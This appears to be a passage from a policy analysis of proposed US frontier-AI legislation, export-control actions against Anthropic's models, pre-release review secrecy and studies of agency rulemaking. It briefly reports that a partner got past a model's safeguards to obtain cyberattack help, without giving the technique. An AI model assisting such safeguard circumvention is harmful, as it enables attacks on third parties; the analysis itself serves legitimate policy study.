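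Under this arrangement, a successor could not freeze the tests in place but could still license lenient verifiers and never revoke a licence. Hashim and colleagues consider the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups asked for such standards, set by the government rather than the companies.

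A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would carry out most of the July bill. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the only basis for the post is a single line in the definitions, although the Under Secretary must write all the required regulations within 180 days. The EPA's repeal of the endangerment finding shows that a motivated agency can work about this fast, but a president who disliked the law could leave the post empty and wait for someone to sue.

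The bill gives the Secretary of Commerce an emergency power to suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the developer may ask for an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington may then review the order, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit. Congress receives a copy of every order and a report twice a year. Each violation can cost up to $10 million per day, and wilful violations are crimes.

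These provisions constrain an overreaching Secretary much more than a lax one. A developer can make the Secretary prove the case for an order, but nobody has a comparable right to make the Secretary issue one. Congress would learn from the reports if the Secretary overused the power, but would learn little about dangers the Secretary had ignored.

The July version also makes this section the "exclusive means" by which any federal official may restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so a president could not avoid the hearing by using an older, vaguer power. This would protect companies from the informal methods that the Trump administration has used to review models, and would equally bind a stricter Democratic president. How serious a drawback this is depends on how well Congress has drafted the emergency power. Fathom, which supports the bill, complains that the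 government needs ways to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers in October drew a similar objection. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now for the government to stop the release of a dangerous model.

### Approval and inspection

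The MONITOR Act goes further than the FRONTIER Act by requiring official approval before release. Independent organisations would still do the testing. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* reports that Schiff argued for mandatory oversight in October. He thinks competition punishes companies that are more careful than their rivals, so voluntary promises will not last.

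A licensing law needs rules on what applicants must show, and the Commerce Department would normally have to make them through notice and comment. Courts would then apply the arbitrary and capricious test unless the act set another. Rejected developers could sue far more easily than members of the public who thought an approval was careless, so the threat of a lawsuit would push officials toward approval. Every delay would work in the opposite direction by keeping a model off the market. Much would depend on who ran the department, as with the EPA's reviews of new chemicals.

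The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, though Maloy is so far its only Republican sponsor. An outline came out on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft followed on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models both before companies used them internally and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

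The draft also gives unusual powers to CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that already evaluates AI models. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep humans meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. A zealous successor could use these powers to almost halt development, while a lax one could ignore them, because the draft does not require CAISI to set any limits.

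Two Democrats want to give Trump's Commerce Department more power than either of the rival bills would, although the political theory predicts that legislators give agencies less discretion when the president belongs to the other party. They may think AI is too dangerous to wait for a friendlier president. The draft's emergency power would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, these measures would begin in January 2029, the month the next president takes office. Trump's appointees would presumably write many of the rules and the next president's would apply them. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem, given the speed of AI progress. It also gives a hostile successor time to repeal rules before they take effect, as Reagan's appointees did with the rule on automatic seat belts.

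The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision depends much less on the regulator than the rest of the draft does. If victims can sue for their own losses, it would continue to deter companies even under a Secretary who never blocked a model.

CAISI's history supports establishing the regulator by statute. The centre began as the U.S. AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how changes in the centre's leadership and staff have affected its independence (*The 2026 Midterms And AI*, 2026). The June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have established the centre in law and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029 (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Such a statute would make the centre harder to abolish,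 but it would not oblige later Congresses to provide the authorised money.

### A threshold that only Congress can change

An older bill shows how a legislature can bind an agency too tightly. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and bar companies from releasing a covered model without taking part. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The department could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution before it took effect.

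A joint resolution needs the same approvals as an ordinary statute, so the department could do little more than suggest changes. If Congress cannot agree, an agency's decision on a major rule normally stands, but under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill the old threshold would remain in force.

If the computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell by two-thirds each year (an invented figure), a model that took 10^26 operations at first would take about 4 × 10^24 three years later. It would be just as dangerous but far below the threshold. Cheaper chips might also lead companies to train harmless models with more than 10^26 operations, and the law would cover them all. A company that benefited from this gap between the threshold and the actual danger would need the support of only one veto player to keep it.

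Locking the threshold would stop a zealous department from extending the law to small developers, and a lax one from raising the threshold until no model qualified. This could be worthwhile for a quantity that changed slowly. Computation is a poor candidate because it matters only as a rough sign of what a model can do, and progress in AI keeps changing how much a model can do with a given amount of computation.

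In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent the premature development of superintelligence, calls the bill a great first step. However, it objects that the bill would not require companies to disclose anything before they train a model or use it internally.

### What a developer may do if the agency fails to act

A narrower proposal, the American AI Security Act, shows why it matters what happens by default when a regulator fails to act. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the bill in November 2026. It would have the National Security Agency (NSA) review powerful models before release, for 30 days that could be extended by 30 more. Developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations, but according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, they could go ahead with a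 release if the government missed its deadline.

The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to be able to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so after an incident. The bill does not provide for review before release.

| Proposal | Before release | If the agency does nothing |
|---|---|---|
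| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Developer publishes its safety plans; no official approval | Model stays available |
| MONITOR Act | Official approval | Model stays off the market |
| SAFE AI Act | Government tests and standards | Secretary must act to block release, though unfinished tests might delay it |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of 30 to 60 days | Developer may release the model |
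| AI Kill Switch Act | No review | System keeps running |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developer takes part in evaluation programme | A developer that has cooperated may release the model |

Under the American AI Security Act, a successor who opposed regulation could prevent it by missing every deadline. An understaffed agency would have the same effect unintentionally, much as the EPA let most new chemicals through before 2016. Under the MONITOR Act, understaffing would instead delay every developer, including those with safe models, unless the final text treated overdue applications as approved. Companies that fear a hostile regulator would therefore be better off with Gottheimer's default, whereas Schiff's is better for people who worry that the regulator will be negligent.

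Emergency powers let developers proceed unless the regulator intervenes, so they are only as useful as the definitions that trigger them. The Kill Switch Act covers systems that companies offer to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill might therefore not have covered that attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction.

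### Whether federal law should displace state law

*Pre-emption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal *ceiling* stops states from setting stricter rules than Congress has, whereas a *floor* displaces only weaker state rules. The choice affects how much damage a lax federal regulator can do, because under a floor the states can still act when the regulator does not.

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The White House nevertheless asked in March 2026 for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and the June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have stopped states from regulating how companies build models for three years. The president of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, opposed this. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for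 frontier AI safety so far, but thought that because it pre-empted state law, it would do more harm than good.

In July, the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to new state obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* defended this version, which generally left states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's November revision changed the federal requirements from a maximum to a minimum, so states could set stricter ones. The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts would also leave stronger state laws in place.

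Technology companies still want one set of rules. The chief economist of their trade group CCIA estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The concern behind the estimate is reasonable, since state legislators introduced more than 1,100 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. But most of these had nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the three state laws on frontier AI closely resemble each other.

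The June draft cleverly set its transparency and auditing duties to expire after three years, together with its freeze on state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). An expiry date normally helps a law's opponents, because any one veto player can end the law by refusing to renew it. Under this draft, companies that wanted to extend the freeze would have had a reason to lobby for renewing their own federal duties.

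A floor has become more attractive to Democrats since the elections gave them 30 governorships and control of Congress. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has said he would reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. Trump could demand a ceiling before signing a bill. Democrats would then have to give up future state laws to get a federal regulator that his appointees would run until 2029.

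## Federal review of AI models and chips outside ordinary rulemaking

The federal government already restricts some AI models and chips, before Congress has created a regulator to do so. It relies partly on export controls, which Congress exempted from most administrative procedure, and partly on agreements that companies can, in theory, refuse. In June 2026 it used export law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models on ninety minutes' notice.

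### The exemption for export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses, mainly through the Commerce Department. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts the department's work under the act from "sections 551, 553 through 559, and 701 through 706" of title 5. Those sections contain most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), including its requirements for notice and comment and its provisions for judicial review. The 2018 act still requires formal hearings for some penalties.

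The exemption is sensible because if Commerce took comments for 30 days on a proposal to stop sales of a chip to China, Chinese buyers would stock up in the meantime. A full public record might also reveal what American intelligence agencies know about a foreign weapons programme. Arms exports have a similar exemption, as ATF's *Administrative procedures inapplicable* shows.

Before amending the export regulations, the president must notify two congressional committees and explain the change. Commerce must report to Congress every year. These requirements take the place of public procedure, and companies and the public have no formal role in making export policy. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and, in rare cases, claims that officials exceeded their statutory powers.

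### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The interim final rule required licences to export advanced chips and the *weights* (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced AI models. It had taken effect two days before publication, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May.

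On 13 May the Trump administration announced in a press release that it was rescinding the rule and had told officials not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found no sign that Commerce had taken the steps needed to rescind the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. Commerce had sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrawn it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The department had submitted the replacement as a final rule, but Tom's Hardware reports that an official said it had never got past an early draft.

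Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked GAO whether the press release was itself a rule that Commerce had to send to Congress. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process. GAO agreed about the planned rescission but found that the order to stop enforcement was a final decision that changed what companies had to do. Commerce therefore had to submit the order to Congress before it could take effect. The export exemption did not remove this duty, which comes from a different law, the Congressional Review Act.

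The law firm Pillsbury wrote after the decision that Commerce had not submitted the policy or said whether it would. Congress could vote to disapprove it, but the president could veto the resolution. Pillsbury also warned exporters that the rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to pursue violations. A later administration could in principle penalise companies that relied on the press release, though they would have a good argument that Commerce had misled them.

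Reagan's appointees had to defend their repeal of the automatic seat-belt rule in court, and lost. Commerce could probably have repealed the diffusion rule with a short notice in the *Federal Register*, since the export statute does not require public comment, but it did not publish even a notice. The exemption from public comment had let the outgoing administration finish the rule quickly, but it also left the rule with little protection.

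Outsiders find it even harder to follow decisions on individual export licences. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. In November 2026 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by then. This oversight after the fact was successful, but it depended on the chairman's willingness to embarrass a president of his own party.

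### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency uses the tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The order rules out any mandatory licence and creates no legally enforceable rights.

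The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that early access could help agencies find dangerous uses before a model's release. It also notes that developers may refuse to take part and that the review may be too short. A later president could revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI.

Administration officials also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

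### The order to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5

On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends these confidential letters to chip companies to require a licence for dealing with a particular customer, often before it publishes a wider rule. The letter to Anthropic was much broader, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

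*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and obtain help with cyberattacks, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. No judge or hearing officer examined either account.

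The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a regulation about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. It is unclear whether using a model counts as an export, because users receive only its answers while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Commerce might argue that foreign competitors can train their own models on those answers. But the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

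On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a list of trusted American organisations. Four days later it withdrew the order, and Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on future model releases, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. Commerce "reserves the right to reevaluate" its decision if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change, according to Deccan Herald's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful AI models*.

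Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. That approval sounds much like the licensing that Trump's order had ruled out four weeks earlier. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers".

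The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order to Anthropic made the review framework "voluntary" in name only. Companies that had seen a competitor lose its best models overnight had a reason to cooperate. However, Meta had not agreed to share its models with the government by the end of June, so it was possible to resist the pressure.

### The case for speed and secrecy

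The administration finished the review framework around 1 August and explained it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others at a private meeting on 4 August (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). It planned to share the details only with participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). People briefed on the framework said it covered closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

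Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its cyber tests, developers could train their models to stay just below the threshold, and attackers would learn which abilities officials worry about most. Speed is another reason to avoid ordinary rulemaking. If officials discover that a model already on sale can help criminals shut down a power grid, proposing a rule and waiting for comments would publicize the danger while leaving the model available. Even the EPA's quick repeal of the endangerment finding took more than six months from proposal to final rule, and AI companies release new models more often than that.

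Critics of the framework accept part of this argument. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government could publish its definitions and criteria without helping attackers. A White House spokesperson replied, in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". This reply defends a general preference for privacy and does not depend on national security.

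The need for speed is also a better reason for acting before a hearing than for never explaining the decision. The order to Anthropic lasted 18 days, long enough for Commerce to publish a summary of its reasons. If Anthropic was right that other models could find the same vulnerabilities, the order did little to improve security. The order also cut off cyber defenders in allied countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

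### What companies and the public could not do

| | Ordinary rule | End of enforcement of the diffusion rule | Order to Anthropic | Pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Published proposal | Press release two days before the main compliance date | Ninety minutes, to Anthropic alone | Executive order, but no published framework |
| Public comment | Yes | No | No | No |
| Reasons | Published, with replies to significant comments | Brief statement in the press release | None published | None published |
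| Review for arbitrariness | Yes | No, because of the export exemption | No, because of the export exemption | Unlikely, since the framework is formally voluntary |

Arthur Rothrock, who runs a small legal software company called Legion, learned of the June order when Fable 5 stopped working mid-project. In *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), he told a court that Legion had no way to ask for its access back or find out how the government chose the trusted partners. He argues that a business can plan around strict rules only if it can read them, and he does not oppose careful review of powerful models. He wrote the declaration to support another lawsuit against the government, but the uncertainty he describes would affect any company that builds on a frontier model.

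Legion sued on 23 June and asked for an immediate injunction. It claimed that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export and emergency-powers statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Commerce withdrew the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). The court therefore never decided whether using a model counts as an export, and Commerce could send another such letter.

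In a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, Anthropic could argue to an appeals court that the government's actions were "arbitrary, capricious and an abuse of discretion", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. That argument is unavailable where the export exemption applies.

The exemption does not cover the Freedom of Information Act (section 552 of title 5), which lets anyone request government records. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, asked in August for the review framework, the names of participating companies and the legal authority for the reviews. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the lawsuit it filed against four federal bodies on 1 September. The group later narrowed its request.

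On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 relevant records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list. The framework is seven pages long. The only record listed on the legal authority for the reviews is a draft executive order from May, which the government withheld partly as confidential legal advice. Another 28 records identify trusted partners, and the government argues that these names come from companies' confidential customer lists. No court appeared to have ruled on the refusal by early November.

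Because the reviews are secret, the public would also struggle to notice if they stopped. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even confirm that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A lax successor could therefore abandon the reviews without withdrawing anything. There is also a risk of overreach, since a successor could copy the June letter and send it to any developer.

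### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards.

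The companies may well keep these promises, since they made them publicly and to a president who can make trouble for them. But the accord is not a statute and gives outsiders no right to see an audit or to sue if a company never commissions one. Illinois, by contrast, will be able to penalise large developers that skip their yearly audits. If a company misses the accord's deadline, the White House can press it to comply, threaten to use an unrelated power against it, or do nothing, and a later president could let the accord lapse without giving a reason.

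## Statistical studies of procedural and structural constraints

Most of the agencies and rules described so far attracted attention because people fought over them, so they may not be typical. Some researchers have collected data on hundreds of agencies or thousands of rules. Policies are hard to compare across agencies, so these researchers have mostly measured how long agencies last, whom they listen to and how quickly they make rules.

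### How long insulated agencies survive

Both Moe and McCubbins's group assumed that an agency's structure is hard to change once Congress has written it into law. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, tested this assumption on federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, excluding advisory commissions and a few other types. The statistical models cover 416 agencies, 250 of which had ended by the close of 1997.

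Lewis recorded which agencies had features that limit the president's influence. One such feature is exemption from the review in which the White House budget office decides how much an agency may ask Congress for. Exempt agencies had an estimated 60 per cent chance of surviving for fifty years, compared with about 20 per cent for other agencies. Agencies whose leaders served fixed terms had about a 35 per cent chance, compared with about 25 per cent for those without fixed terms. The models controlled for other differences between agencies, including their function and whether their task was temporary.

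The fifty-year figures are mostly projections, since only agencies that began by 1947 could have reached that age during the study. The estimate for fixed terms is also imprecise, and passes only the looser of Lewis's two significance tests. For the budget result, Lewis knew which agencies had the exemption but not when they got it, and some got it after they began. An agency that lasts for decades has more time to win an exemption, so long survival may partly explain the exemption. Most of the exempt agencies were government corporations such as Amtrak, or bodies attached to Congress or the courts, and only a few, such as the Consumer Product Safety Commission, regulated companies.

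Another set of models included year-to-year political changes. An agency's risk of ending was 65 per cent higher when a different party held the presidency than when the agency began. A hypothetical risk of 4 per cent a year, for example, would rise to 6.6 per cent. The risk was also about 60 per cent higher when one party controlled both Congress and the presidency. Successors can pass new laws most easily in those years, so this result supports the idea that veto players protect agencies.

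Lewis suggests that Congress also has less reason to abolish insulated agencies, because presidents cannot move those agencies' policies far from what the middle of Congress wants. Agencies required to have commissioners from both parties were more than twice as likely to survive for fifty years as those without the requirement, even though it does not make an agency legally harder to abolish. But only 23 agencies had this requirement, and Lewis had to assume that insulated agencies' policies were closer to Congress's wishes, because there was no valid way to measure policy across agencies.

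Lewis's study measures how long organisations survive under structural protection, not the content of their policies or the effect of their procedures. Policy can change while an agency survives. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments, despite its members' fixed terms. Policy can also outlast an agency. Lewis counts four narcotics agencies as terminated because the government replaced them with the Drug Enforcement Administration, although the change strengthened drug enforcement.

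These survival rates therefore offer little reassurance to a coalition that fears a lax successor. For example, the Federal Trade Commission survived four decades in which it started almost no new consumer protection rules. Fixed terms also probably protect agencies less now than in the period Lewis studied, since presidents can now dismiss most commissioners without cause.

### Whose influence procedures increase

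If deck-stacking works, agencies should respond most to the groups Congress meant to favour. Steven Balla's study of Medicare fees, *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, found instead that the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money. This fits Asimow's point that a law's opponents can comment too.

Balla's result concerns one reform, and Congress had not designed the procedure he studied for that reform. A stricter test of deck-stacking would examine a procedure that gives particular groups an advantage, such as the payments that once helped consumer groups take part in the Federal Trade Commission's hearings. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh's study of state procedure acts is not such a test.

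Agencies can also answer public comments without conceding to them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, summarise a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. When agencies cited public comments, about two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love thinks they do this to protect their rules in court while keeping the policy they wanted. A duty to answer comments may therefore constrain a successor agency less than the length of its answers suggests.

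Neal Woods used a survey of state administrators to examine three other procedures: cost-benefit analysis, risk assessment and economic impact analysis. Administrators whose agencies had to carry out these analyses thought elected officials had less influence over the content of rules. The pattern was clearest for cost-benefit analysis. If politicians used these requirements to control agencies, one would expect the opposite. An agency with a detailed analysis may find it easier to resist a governor or legislator who wants something different.

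The result conflicts less with Moe's account, in which a coalition that expects to lose power wants to limit later politicians' influence over the agency. But reducing that influence may not preserve the coalition's original bargain, since the agency's own staff may gain the influence that politicians lose. Woods also relied on administrators' perceptions, and the causation could be reversed if legislators who already have little influence are more likely to demand analyses.

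### Whether procedure slows rulemaking

Many administrative lawyers believe that courts, presidents and Congress have added so many requirements since the 1970s that rulemaking has "ossified", meaning that agencies cannot make necessary rules within a reasonable time. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, looked for evidence of this at the Department of the Interior, whose work ranges from mining to endangered species. They collected 2,792 proposals and 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990 and compared the years up to 1975 with those after.

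| Interior Department | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
| Rules finished within a year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50 per cent more rules a year in the later period, and only 17 rules in the whole study took five years or longer. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification is fairly weak. The slowdown was still considerable, since the share of rules finished within 200 days fell by half. Some of the extra time went into better explanations. In 1959 the Park Service could finish a rule by stating that it had considered everything relevant, whereas in 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments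 on signs and structures in a park in Washington.

Congress had given the department new work, so the growth in the number of rules does not show that procedure was harmless. The Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by more than 170 per cent, largely because of the Endangered Species Act of 1973. Yackee and Yackee also could not count controversial rules that officials never proposed because they expected trouble.

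Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study missed most of the delay, because agencies may work on a proposal for years before publishing it so that it will survive in court. He cites research by Wendy Wagner and colleagues on 90 EPA rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. He also thinks 1975 is the wrong dividing line, because lower courts had begun adding burdens in the 1960s and the Supreme Court removed some of them in 1973 and 1978.

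Pierce's most important objection is that ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, of which federal agencies issue about a hundred a year. He agrees that agencies can quickly make routine rules, which presumably make up most of the Interior data. But he also suggests that most of the rules in the study really took six to eight years, which is hard to reconcile with his view that most rules are routine. He acknowledges that he is not a neutral observer and that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules.

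Several studies with wider coverage support Yackee and Yackee. Their earlier paper, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It suggests that procedural constraints may speed rules up at first, though this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (2025), they surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies, whose answers suggest that the agencies issue many rules quickly. However, these leaders may rate their own agencies too favorably.

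Individual cases cannot settle the dispute. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) points out that uncertainty or disagreement inside an agency may delay a rule that White House review seems to be stalling. It cites a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no relationship between White House review and how long the rules took.

Rules on frontier AI would probably belong to Pierce's high-stakes group, so the Interior averages are a poor guide to how long they would take. Closer comparisons conflict, since the Federal Trade Commission made its rules slowly and the EPA repealed the endangerment finding quickly.

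A coalition worried about successors needs to know how much procedure delays a hostile one. The Interior study cannot show this because it does not separate repeals from new rules or routine updates. *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* (O'Connell 2008) comes closer by tracking federal rulemaking through changes of power between 1983 and 2003. Presidents generally started fewer rules in their first year than in later years, and agencies finished more in the last quarter of each administration. Procedure could explain the slow first year, but so could slow appointments. Agencies also issued more binding rules without prior comment over the period, which suggests that some were avoiding the procedure.

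Counting rules is not a good test of overreach either. *Regulatory Productivity in Federal Administration* (Peterson and Napolio, 2022) uses data on more than 38,000 rules to argue that federal agencies are much less domineering than their critics suggest. But a single rule that extended licensing to every small AI developer could do more harm than hundreds of routine ones.

### Who supplies evidence on AI policy

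The theory of procedural control predicts that whoever supplies an agency's evidence will influence its decisions. In November 2026, Tran and colleagues published a study of the evidence cited in public comments on federal AI policy. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, then removed mass campaigns and attachments shorter than two pages, leaving 2,664 comments. Most of the short submissions they excluded came from individuals, so the results mainly describe organisations and unusually committed members of the public.

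A language model extracted the citations from each comment. In 101 documents that the researchers had marked by hand, it found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citations, depending on their form. The researchers then sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length constant.

| Commenter | All citations (business = 1) | Research articles (business = 1) |
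|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | 1.1 (no clear difference) |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Companies mostly cited websites. Their trade associations cited legal sources more than three times as often as the companies did, so companies may leave much of the legal argument to the associations. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that industry can use public comments alone to control regulators' information and so capture them.

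A count of citations does not fully support that conclusion. A developer that describes unpublished tests of its own model has no outside source to cite, though an agency may need this information most. Companies also submitted more of the comments in the sample than any other group. Tran and colleagues themselves mention earlier research in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and a survey in which former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

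More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once. Just 38 commenters, including companies, universities and civil society groups, accounted for 55 per cent of these self-citations. About 42 per cent of the citations to research were to preprints, papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. AI moves so fast that an agency that ignored preprints would miss much of the latest evidence, but an agency that used them would need staff competent to judge them.

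The study does not measure whether this evidence changed agencies' decisions, and many of the proposals and requests have not led to regulation. It does suggest that a public comment period would bring an AI regulator much published research from people outside the industry. If a later agency head wanted to weaken a safety test, critics could put that research on the record, and a court could ask why the agency had disregarded it. Comments are much less useful for learning about a model that only its developer has tested, because a comment period does not oblige the developer to reveal the results.

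## When procedural constraints hold and when they fail

Statistical studies cannot show how much procedure delays a hostile successor, so most of the evidence must come from individual cases. The three AI cases in the table have produced almost no results yet.

| Case | What procedure stopped or slowed | What it did not stop | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act | Repeal of the automatic seat-belt rule | Changes that an agency could explain properly | Insurers sued and judges demanded reasons |
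| Clean Air Act | Repeal of greenhouse gas standards, which took a full rulemaking | The repeal taking effect before any court ruled on it | A determined agency and slow courts |
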